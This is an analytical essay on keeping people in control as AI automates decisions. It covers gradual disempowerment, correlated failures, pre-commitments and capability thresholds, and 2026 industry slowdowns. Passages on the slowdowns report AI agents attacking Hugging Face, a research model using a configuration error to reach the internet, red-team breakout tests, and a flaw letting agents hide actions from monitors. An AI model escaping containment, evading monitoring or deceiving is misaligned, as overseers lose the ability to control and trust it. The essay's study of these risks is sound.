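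Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI", meaning AI that reliably serves people's interests. He compares leaving big decisions to people in a fast-growing, complex world with leaving them to a ten-year-old.

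This argument depends on the AI being aligned. Parents have usually shown for years that they care about their child, but nobody has comparable evidence about an AI system that does not yet exist. Davidson accepts the need for such evidence. He opposes keeping people in charge once there is strong evidence that AI is aligned, so someone could agree with him and still oppose handing over control today.

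The argument about lost benefits is strongest when a mistake is easy to reverse. If an AI system designs thousands of new materials on a computer, a company loses little by letting it work without approvals and testing the best ones later. A temporary delay postpones most benefits of growth, while a catastrophe could end them permanently. But someone who dies during the delay never receives the benefits that were postponed.

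### One error copied many times

Copies of the same system can all fail in the same way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that if essential institutions depend on shared AI models, they may tend to fail together. This can be much more dangerous than you would expect from the average error rate.

Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 2% chance of failing this year, and can cope with up to ten failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten banks fail is less than 1 in 100,000. If all the banks use the same software and fail together, the chance is 1 in 50. The expected number of failures is two in both cases, so a test that uses only average losses would miss the difference. Even if the shared software halved each bank's risk, the chance of losing every bank would still be 1 in 100.

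Shared software can cause widespread harm even when it makes no important decisions. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Shared AI could also cause harm without crashing. If every employer uses the same program to sort job applications, anyone it misjudges may get no interviews. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model to show that companies can make worse hiring decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them.

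People's errors can be correlated too. European doctors bled their patients for centuries because they had learned the same mistaken theory. A company can correct every copy of a program at once, whereas retraining a profession takes years. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a correction may not undo the harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, yet technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

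Using several systems would reduce the risk, as long as they really differ. But two companies may sell models under different names that were trained on much of the same data. Human reviewers may also add some variety, but not if they simply accept the machine's recommendation.

### Choices that prediction cannot settle

In some decisions, people disagree about what is valuable. Suppose a hospital has one liver to transplant. A patient of 25 has a 50% chance of gaining 40 years of life, and a patient of 60 is certain to gain 15. An accurate program can calculate that the younger patient gains 20 years on average, but it cannot show that doctors should maximise years of life rather than choose the patient who is certain to benefit or the one who has waited longest.

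Someone therefore has to choose the values a system is built to serve. The system might learn them from people's past choices, or predict what people would decide after careful thought. This could work well when people broadly agree. But past choices include many that people now regret, such as refusing to hire women, so somebody still has to decide which choices the system should learn from. People also develop their values by arguing about real decisions. If a parliament asked a machine to predict the conclusion of a debate instead of holding one, its members might never discover the considerations that would have changed their minds.

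Kulveit and colleagues add that culture shapes what people want. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it could influence the preferences it is supposed to follow. But newspapers and advertisers have long influenced people too, and a person who asks for advice does not automatically lose control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself. The harm depends partly on whether deferring distorts people's view of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own.

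### People who can answer for a decision

A decision also needs legitimacy, meaning that the people it affects have good reason to accept it even when they dislike it. If software could predict election results with 99.9% accuracy, a government that used it instead of holding elections would nearly always appoint the candidate who would have won, but the voters would not have chosen anyone. They would also have no way to punish a government that had failed them.

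Accountability gives people a remedy. If an official wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person can ask for reasons and appeal, and a minister can dismiss the official. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems may become too complex for people to review, so reviewing them would depend on more AI.

Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions are often opaque too. A judge may not know that hunger or prejudice affected a sentence, whereas a government can publish a simple formula for everyone to inspect. This is a good argument for simple formulas, but a much weaker one for a large AI model whose developers cannot fully explain its answers. Keeping a person in the process also does not guarantee accountability, since a clerk with no real power may take the blame for a machine's mistake.

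Democracies already delegate important decisions to unelected officials. Many parliaments, for instance, let an independent central bank set interest rates, and they can change the law if the bank does badly. A parliament might similarly have the right to delegate a decision to a machine. This would be easier to defend if the parliament kept the power and knowledge to take the decision back.

### Skills that people may need again

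Bainbridge warned that operators lose their skills when they only watch a machine. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the damage can begin before a machine takes over, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to do a job soon, employers stop training staff for it and students choose other careers. The resulting staff shortage makes automation necessary, even if the AI is worse than people had hoped.

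In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists could within five years. The schools continued to train them, and nearly a decade later American hospitals still had trouble hiring enough. If the schools had followed his advice, hospitals would now have far fewer doctors to read scans or check the software that helps them.

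Losing a skill is often harmless. Few people can now shoe a horse, and it would be wasteful to teach everyone. A skill is worth preserving if people would need it after a machine failed and could not relearn it in time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. That training costs little because it takes only a few hours, but keeping up the skills of thousands of doctors would cost much more.

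### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these concerns into a broader argument about what happens if AI replaces people in most of their roles. They first observe that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator cannot neglect everyone.

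The next step in the argument is that AI makes people less necessary. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies loses less if its citizens are poor and badly educated. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons might not. Voting may continue even as elected politicians increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain them. AI could also help institutions that already profit from harming people, such as companies that sell addictive products, do so more effectively.

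Changes in one part of society can weaken another. Companies that profit from AI can use their profits to lobby for laws that favour further automation. Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI to support people who have lost their wages, those people become dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer get land, energy or food, because AI systems use these more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner. It might also be hard to notice from early statistics, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

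Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI's output before they lose the incentive to help citizens. It weakens its case by falsely claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on citizens while allowing them little political power, which is closer to the milder outcome.

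Norway is also rich in oil, but it was already a stable democracy when the oil was discovered and has remained one. Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian, while Michael Ross has argued that since about 1980 oil has helped authoritarian governments survive. The comparison with rentier states supports Kulveit and colleagues' concern but does not show that people would lose power whenever a government stopped needing them. Every rentier state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so none of them tests the full argument.

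### Criticisms of gradual disempowerment

Davidson finds the economic step unconvincing. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and land, could ask AI to invest for them, and could tax anything AI systems earned. Since relatively few people own most of the capital, he expects power to concentrate in a small group, but not to leave human hands. He also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

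*Also very rough response*, a co-author's reply to him in an online discussion, argues that property is secure only while a state protects it, so people without wages would depend even more on the state. Formal power can also become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. The example shows that someone can keep a title without the power, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost unnoticed.

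The outcome Davidson expects would hardly be better for most people. If a hundred people controlled every army and company, humans would still be in charge, but almost everyone alive would have lost their influence. The disagreement therefore matters more for predicting who would hold power than for deciding whether most people stand to lose influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out people's resistance. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore provoke strikes, new laws or violent conflict before the AI arrives.

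Resistance is likely, but it does not always succeed. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later generations of workers did win shorter hours and safer factories, partly because employers still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this source of power would disappear. They also suggest that governments with advanced AI could stop protests before they began.

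Another defence is that different parts of society can correct one another. A government can regulate companies, and voters can replace the government. Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each of these answers is reasonable alone, but all of them fail if every part of society needs people less at the same time. This reply works only if the change affects every part at once. If AI replaced factory workers but not soldiers, judges or voters, the people in those other roles could still act.

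Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but governments often neglect a slowly worsening problem until it becomes a crisis. By then, people might have lost some of the means to correct it. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly distinguish delegating decisions from permanent disempowerment. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to decide, replace the system or change the arrangement. Their loss of power becomes permanent only if all realistic ways of regaining influence also disappear, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

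### Fast executives and slow legislatures

Speed can also shift power from some people to others. Under traditional constitutions, legislatures debate rules for the future, courts judge past events, and presidents or prime ministers act in the present. Alexander Hamilton defended having a single American president in 1788 partly because one person can act with more "dispatch" than a group.

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that faster social and economic change upsets the balance between the branches of government. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* begins with the philosopher John Dewey's 1935 observation that industry had changed fastest, with politics some way behind and law even further back. Scheuerman's 2004 book, as the website Rhuthmos describes it, argues that high speed favours the executive, which was meant to act quickly, over legislatures and courts, which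 were meant to deliberate. He returned to the subject in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024).

The American bank rescue of 2008 fits his account, since Congress acted in a hurry and gave the Treasury wide discretion. But a few examples cannot show that speed is the main cause of executives' growing power. Wars, stronger political parties and larger bureaucracies have also strengthened them. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, the political scientist van Kersbergen complains that the broader theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. Executives also do not always act quickly. The British government, for example, was slow to respond to Covid-19 in early 2020.

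Some scholars are less worried about the shift. *Separation of Powers Metatheory* cites the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argued in 2010 that the separation of powers had already "collapsed". They thought elections and public opinion could still restrain a president when Congress and the courts could not. But elections happen only every few years. If technology accelerates while people's thinking and elections do not, a president could make many more important decisions between elections.

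If executives gain power over legislatures because they act faster, as Scheuerman argues, machines could gain power over executives for the same reason. A president who approves a machine's plan because there is no time to consider another one still has the legal authority to decide but has lost much of the choice. Automation could also help legislatures, for instance by summarising evidence or finding errors in draft laws, which might reduce the executive's advantage. Which effect is larger will depend partly on who gets the best systems first.

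### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would end if people had better evidence, but others would not. Most practical decisions involve both kinds:

| Decision | What evidence could show | What people would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a parole board with a formula | Which predicts new crimes more accurately | How many harmless people to keep in prison to prevent one crime |
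| Ending human review of a company's software | How much delay the reviewers cause and how many errors they catch | How much risk the company may impose on others |
| Letting a machine set a public policy | Whether people could notice and reverse a bad decision in time | Whether better results justify giving citizens less say |
| Letting AI do most paid work | Whether governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer need | Whether a comfortable life with little influence is good enough |

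Two people could agree on every fact about the parole formula and still disagree about using it. One might think that every prisoner deserves to have a person hear his case. The other might think it wrong to keep someone in prison because a less accurate board misjudged him. More data about accuracy would matter to the second person but might not matter to the first.

How people respond to uncertainty also depends on their values. Suppose nobody knows whether a new system's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. Further tests might narrow the range, but a government has to decide what to do in the meantime. Someone who mainly fears irreversible harm will want strong evidence of safety before removing people from decisions, while someone who thinks mostly of patients waiting for a cure may want equally strong evidence before keeping people involved.

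Other arguments persist because people use the same word differently. Davidson and his critics, for example, disagree partly about what counts as aligned AI. A government's AI system might follow the president's wishes, the law or the interests of citizens, and these can conflict. A system that always obeyed the president could help him rule as a dictator, while one that protected the government as an institution might ignore both him and the voters. Better engineering could make a system follow its developers' choice more reliably, but people would still have to decide whom it should serve.

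## Ways to keep people in charge without a person at every step

People can decide whom a machine should serve without approving everything it does. For example, a city council can set the rules for its traffic lights and let them change automatically. That authority is harder to keep when a problem grows faster than people usually make decisions.

Halving the delay before a response takes effect helps exactly as much as making the problem take twice as long to double. People can shorten the delay by agreeing on a response in advance or making their institutions faster, or they can slow the problem's growth. They can also leave quick decisions to machines and make the irreversible ones themselves.

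### Agreeing on a response in advance

A pre-commitment is a response that people agree on in advance and that takes effect when a stated condition is met. This lets them debate the rule before an emergency, while they have time. Stock exchanges' circuit breakers work this way, as do automatic stabilisers, the taxes and benefits that cushion a recession without a new law.

Unemployment insurance is a good example. If a factory closes, its workers claim benefits, and within weeks the government is spending more in their town. The workers can keep buying food and paying rent, which protects other people's jobs. Government spending falls again as they find work.

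Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani estimated the effect in 2016 by comparing American counties with more and less generous benefits. Where benefits were one standard deviation more generous, a bad shock did 7% less damage to employment growth. Each extra dollar of benefits added about $1.90 to the local economy. The effect on a whole country may be smaller, because some of the money a county receives comes from taxpayers elsewhere. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis modelled the whole American economy in the same year and concluded that its stabilisers had done little to smooth total output, though they found a larger effect when the central bank could not cut interest rates any further.

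A pre-commitment also depends on a good trigger. The US Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of unemployment payments in a state when its unemployment rate is high and clearly above that of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that states were about to fail the comparison, so Congress had to let them look back three years instead. Congress had also created a separate emergency programme, which lapsed for about seven weeks in summer 2010 while senators argued about renewing it.

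A trigger can go off by mistake too. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending households money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Her rule fits past American recessions well, but it also signalled one in July 2024, and the economy kept growing for the rest of that year. Unnecessary payments waste money but do little lasting harm, so a government can use a sensitive trigger for them and accept a rate of false alarms that would be unacceptable for a missile launch.

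AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are commitments they make in advance about their own models. A company might promise to add specific safeguards before releasing any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, compares these promises to the rough first version of a product. He accepts that they are often vague and poorly justified, but thinks companies will learn faster by trying and revising them than by waiting for research that could take decades to mature.

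Because safeguards take time to build, a threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. If danger begins at level X, the capability doubles every d months and the safeguards take L months, the trigger should be no higher than

X / 2^(L/d)

If a model's skill at helping to make weapons doubles every four months and safeguards take a year to prepare, a company has to start preparing them when that skill is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. Nobody can measure the skill this precisely, so companies have to guess how much margin they need.

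Thresholds have had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for dangerous weapons. Earlier that month, however, the company had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can withdraw a trigger it sets for itself, and has most reason to when keeping the promise would hurt its business. Ending unemployment insurance, by contrast, would require a legislative vote.

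People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's remaining thresholds, whereas anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. When a METR researcher judged in November that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatically faster research, no outside body had the power to settle the question.

### Slowing the process down

By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were arguing for a way to slow the whole industry. Signatories of July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and political tools to slow all the leading developers together. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

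OpenAI slowed down in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It used the time to tighten security and monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the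 risk.

Under his plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon did the same.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

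On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the initial training of its next model from November to January. It said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, while smaller research projects continued. The delay was still in effect in early December.

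Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 120 days and made no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so returning to the old pace would take a 120-day wait even if all progress stopped during it.

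OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity may also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI also doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

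Competition is the most obvious obstacle to all these plans. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Minyang Jiang of the company Credibly argues that a company that pulls back falls behind those that keep going. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies don't also slow down, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger and the objection therefore weaker.

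American companies could agree to slow down together, but a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Legislation would remove that problem and bind every American company, but its political prospects were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, while China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

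Some critics doubt that slowing down hurts the leading companies much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI told PYMNTS that training new models costs billions of dollars, although most business customers do not use the best models they can already buy. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day. The rise therefore does not show that investors liked the delay, though they clearly did not panic. If pauses do companies little harm, companies can pause more often, but they also deserve less credit for making a sacrifice.

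Verification is harder. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

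Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. However, the prospectus does not confirm the exact dates.

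Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Zvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that rivals have verified promises before, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. Those inspectors could count missiles, but an AI inspector would have to know what thousands of computers were calculating, which is easier to hide than a large data centre.

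Slowing down also postpones benefits. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) replies that companies have not caught up with the AI they already have. In one survey, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of American working hours by August 2025. This is a good answer for office work but a weaker one for medicine, where one laboratory with a better model might find a drug that thousands of patients need. A slowdown aimed at AI research and dangerous abilities would harm patients less than one that also held back medical tools, if companies could separate the two.

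### Making institutions faster

A legislature can shorten the delay by letting a specialised agency write rules within fixed limits. Congress, for example, lets the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent danger, without waiting for the usual scientific review. In late December 2017, the agency announced a ban on all chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, to stop chemists from evading the law by slightly altering a molecule. The ban took effect 39 days later.

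The 2018 US emergency ban on fentanyl-related substances was supposed to last two years. Congress extended it repeatedly, then made it permanent in 2025, although critics objected that some of the banned substances might be harmless or medically useful and that the ban made them harder to study. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a hurried rule, but they may find it easier to renew the rule than to examine it.

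Standing emergency bodies also save time, because their members already know their powers and one another. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and they tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, a Friday. Regulators closed the bank that day and promised on Sunday to protect every deposit. Congress had created the agencies, their funds and the voting procedure years before. But the bank's supervisors had spent much longer than a weekend deciding how seriously to take the danger, and 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

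AI can speed up some of the reading and writing. In 2025, British officials used an AI program to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government reported that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. The total time saved depends on how much of the process is spent sorting. If officials normally spend two months sorting comments in a process that takes four years, instant sorting would shorten the process by about 4%.

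Reaching agreement usually takes longer than reading, and researchers have tested AI for this too. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups wrote their views on a political question. One AI model drafted statements that the group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best combined ranking, then revised it after members criticised it.

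The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the machine's modest advantage does not show that it could replace a skilled negotiator. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The groups also had no money to divide and no duty to carry out their agreements.

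In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something closer to a real decision. Nearly 8,000 area residents voted on about 4,000 ideas for its future, and AI tools from Google helped organise the results. More than 2,000 ideas won support from at least 80% of those who voted on them. Residents found agreement quickly, but the exercise had no comparison group and did not make them choose which ideas to pay for. People may also refuse to take part. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse.

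AI may help officials see a problem sooner. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to make forecasts with the help of a language model. Their forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. But a deliberately overconfident version of the assistant helped about as much as the version designed to give good advice, so the benefit may have come partly from having any number to start from. The experiment does not show that officials would notice bad advice in a crisis.

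*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing such tools before progress accelerates, so that people already use them when they face urgent decisions. This could leave governments dependent on the companies they regulate. Suppose an agency uses one company's model to summarise public comments on a rule that would apply to that company. The model could leave out the strongest criticism, by accident or design, and officials who read only the summary would not know. The agency might also hesitate to restrict a model that its own staff need every day. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments already rely on AI companies for some of their operations and sometimes for investment and taxes.

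An agency can limit this risk by using models from several suppliers, running some on its own computers and having officials read a random sample of the original comments. It should also practice working without the tools. An office that relied on either of the Anthropic models under US export controls in June 2026 would have lost access to it within hours.

### Sorting decisions by speed and reversibility

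An organisation can assign a human role to each kind of decision by asking whether a person has time to decide and whether anyone can undo the result. If people have time but cannot undo a mistake, a named person should approve the action. If people can undo the action, a machine can take it, and people can set the machine's limits and audit the results. The table applies this to an imaginary power grid operator.

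| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | Less than a second | Usually, once the fault clears | Engineers set the limits beforehand and review each event |
| Switch equipment to correct the voltage | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Software acts, and an operator watches and can intervene |
| Cut off districts to save the grid | Seconds | They can restore power, but not always undo the harm | Officials choose the order beforehand and investigate every use |
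| Choose tomorrow's power stations | Hours | Yes, until the stations need to start | Software proposes a schedule and an operator approves it |
| Restart the grid after a blackout | Hours | A mistake could cause another collapse | A named operator approves each stage |
| Let a power station close permanently | Months | Rarely | A regulator decides after a public consultation |

In Spain before the 2025 blackout, this approach would have let software switch the voltage equipment and held a named person responsible for not replacing the unavailable power station the night before.

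Cutting off power to districts is the hardest case in the table, because there is no time to ask anyone and a patient who relies on a home ventilator could die. Choosing the districts in advance helps only a little if every possible list includes such patients. The operator can also give these patients backup batteries and keep more power in reserve so that it seldom has to cut anyone off. If an irreversible decision leaves no time for judgement and nobody can make it safer, people can refuse to let a machine make it at all. The main argument against automatic nuclear retaliation is that it is such a decision.

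Audits have their own delay. Suppose software makes 10,000 reversible decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If auditors check 300 random decisions a day and recognise every mistake, their chance of finding at least one on a given day is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

They would need ten days for a 95% chance, and by then the software would have made about 100 mistakes. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are wrong electricity bills, which the company can refund, but not if they are wrong medical operations.

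The sorting can also fail when many small reversible actions add up to something permanent, as when a bank refuses a shopkeeper one loan after another until the shop closes. Agents may also keep following an instruction after the reasons for it no longer apply and the person who gave it has moved to another job. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore name a person for every consequential decision, including agents' standing instructions. They would record any challenge before the decision and publish how many decisions changed as a result. An organisation could also give each instruction an expiry date, so that someone has to renew it.

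Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people give software a bad rule to apply. From 2016, the government largely automated its search for people who had received too much in benefits, raising the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

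Refunds could not undo the distress of people who had spent years under a false debt. Yet an agency that looked only at the demand letters might have classed them as safe to automate, because each was quick to send and easy to withdraw on paper. The critical decision was to treat average income as proof of a debt. Officials had plenty of time to make it, and in 2014 government lawyers had warned that the method might be unlawful without a change in the law.
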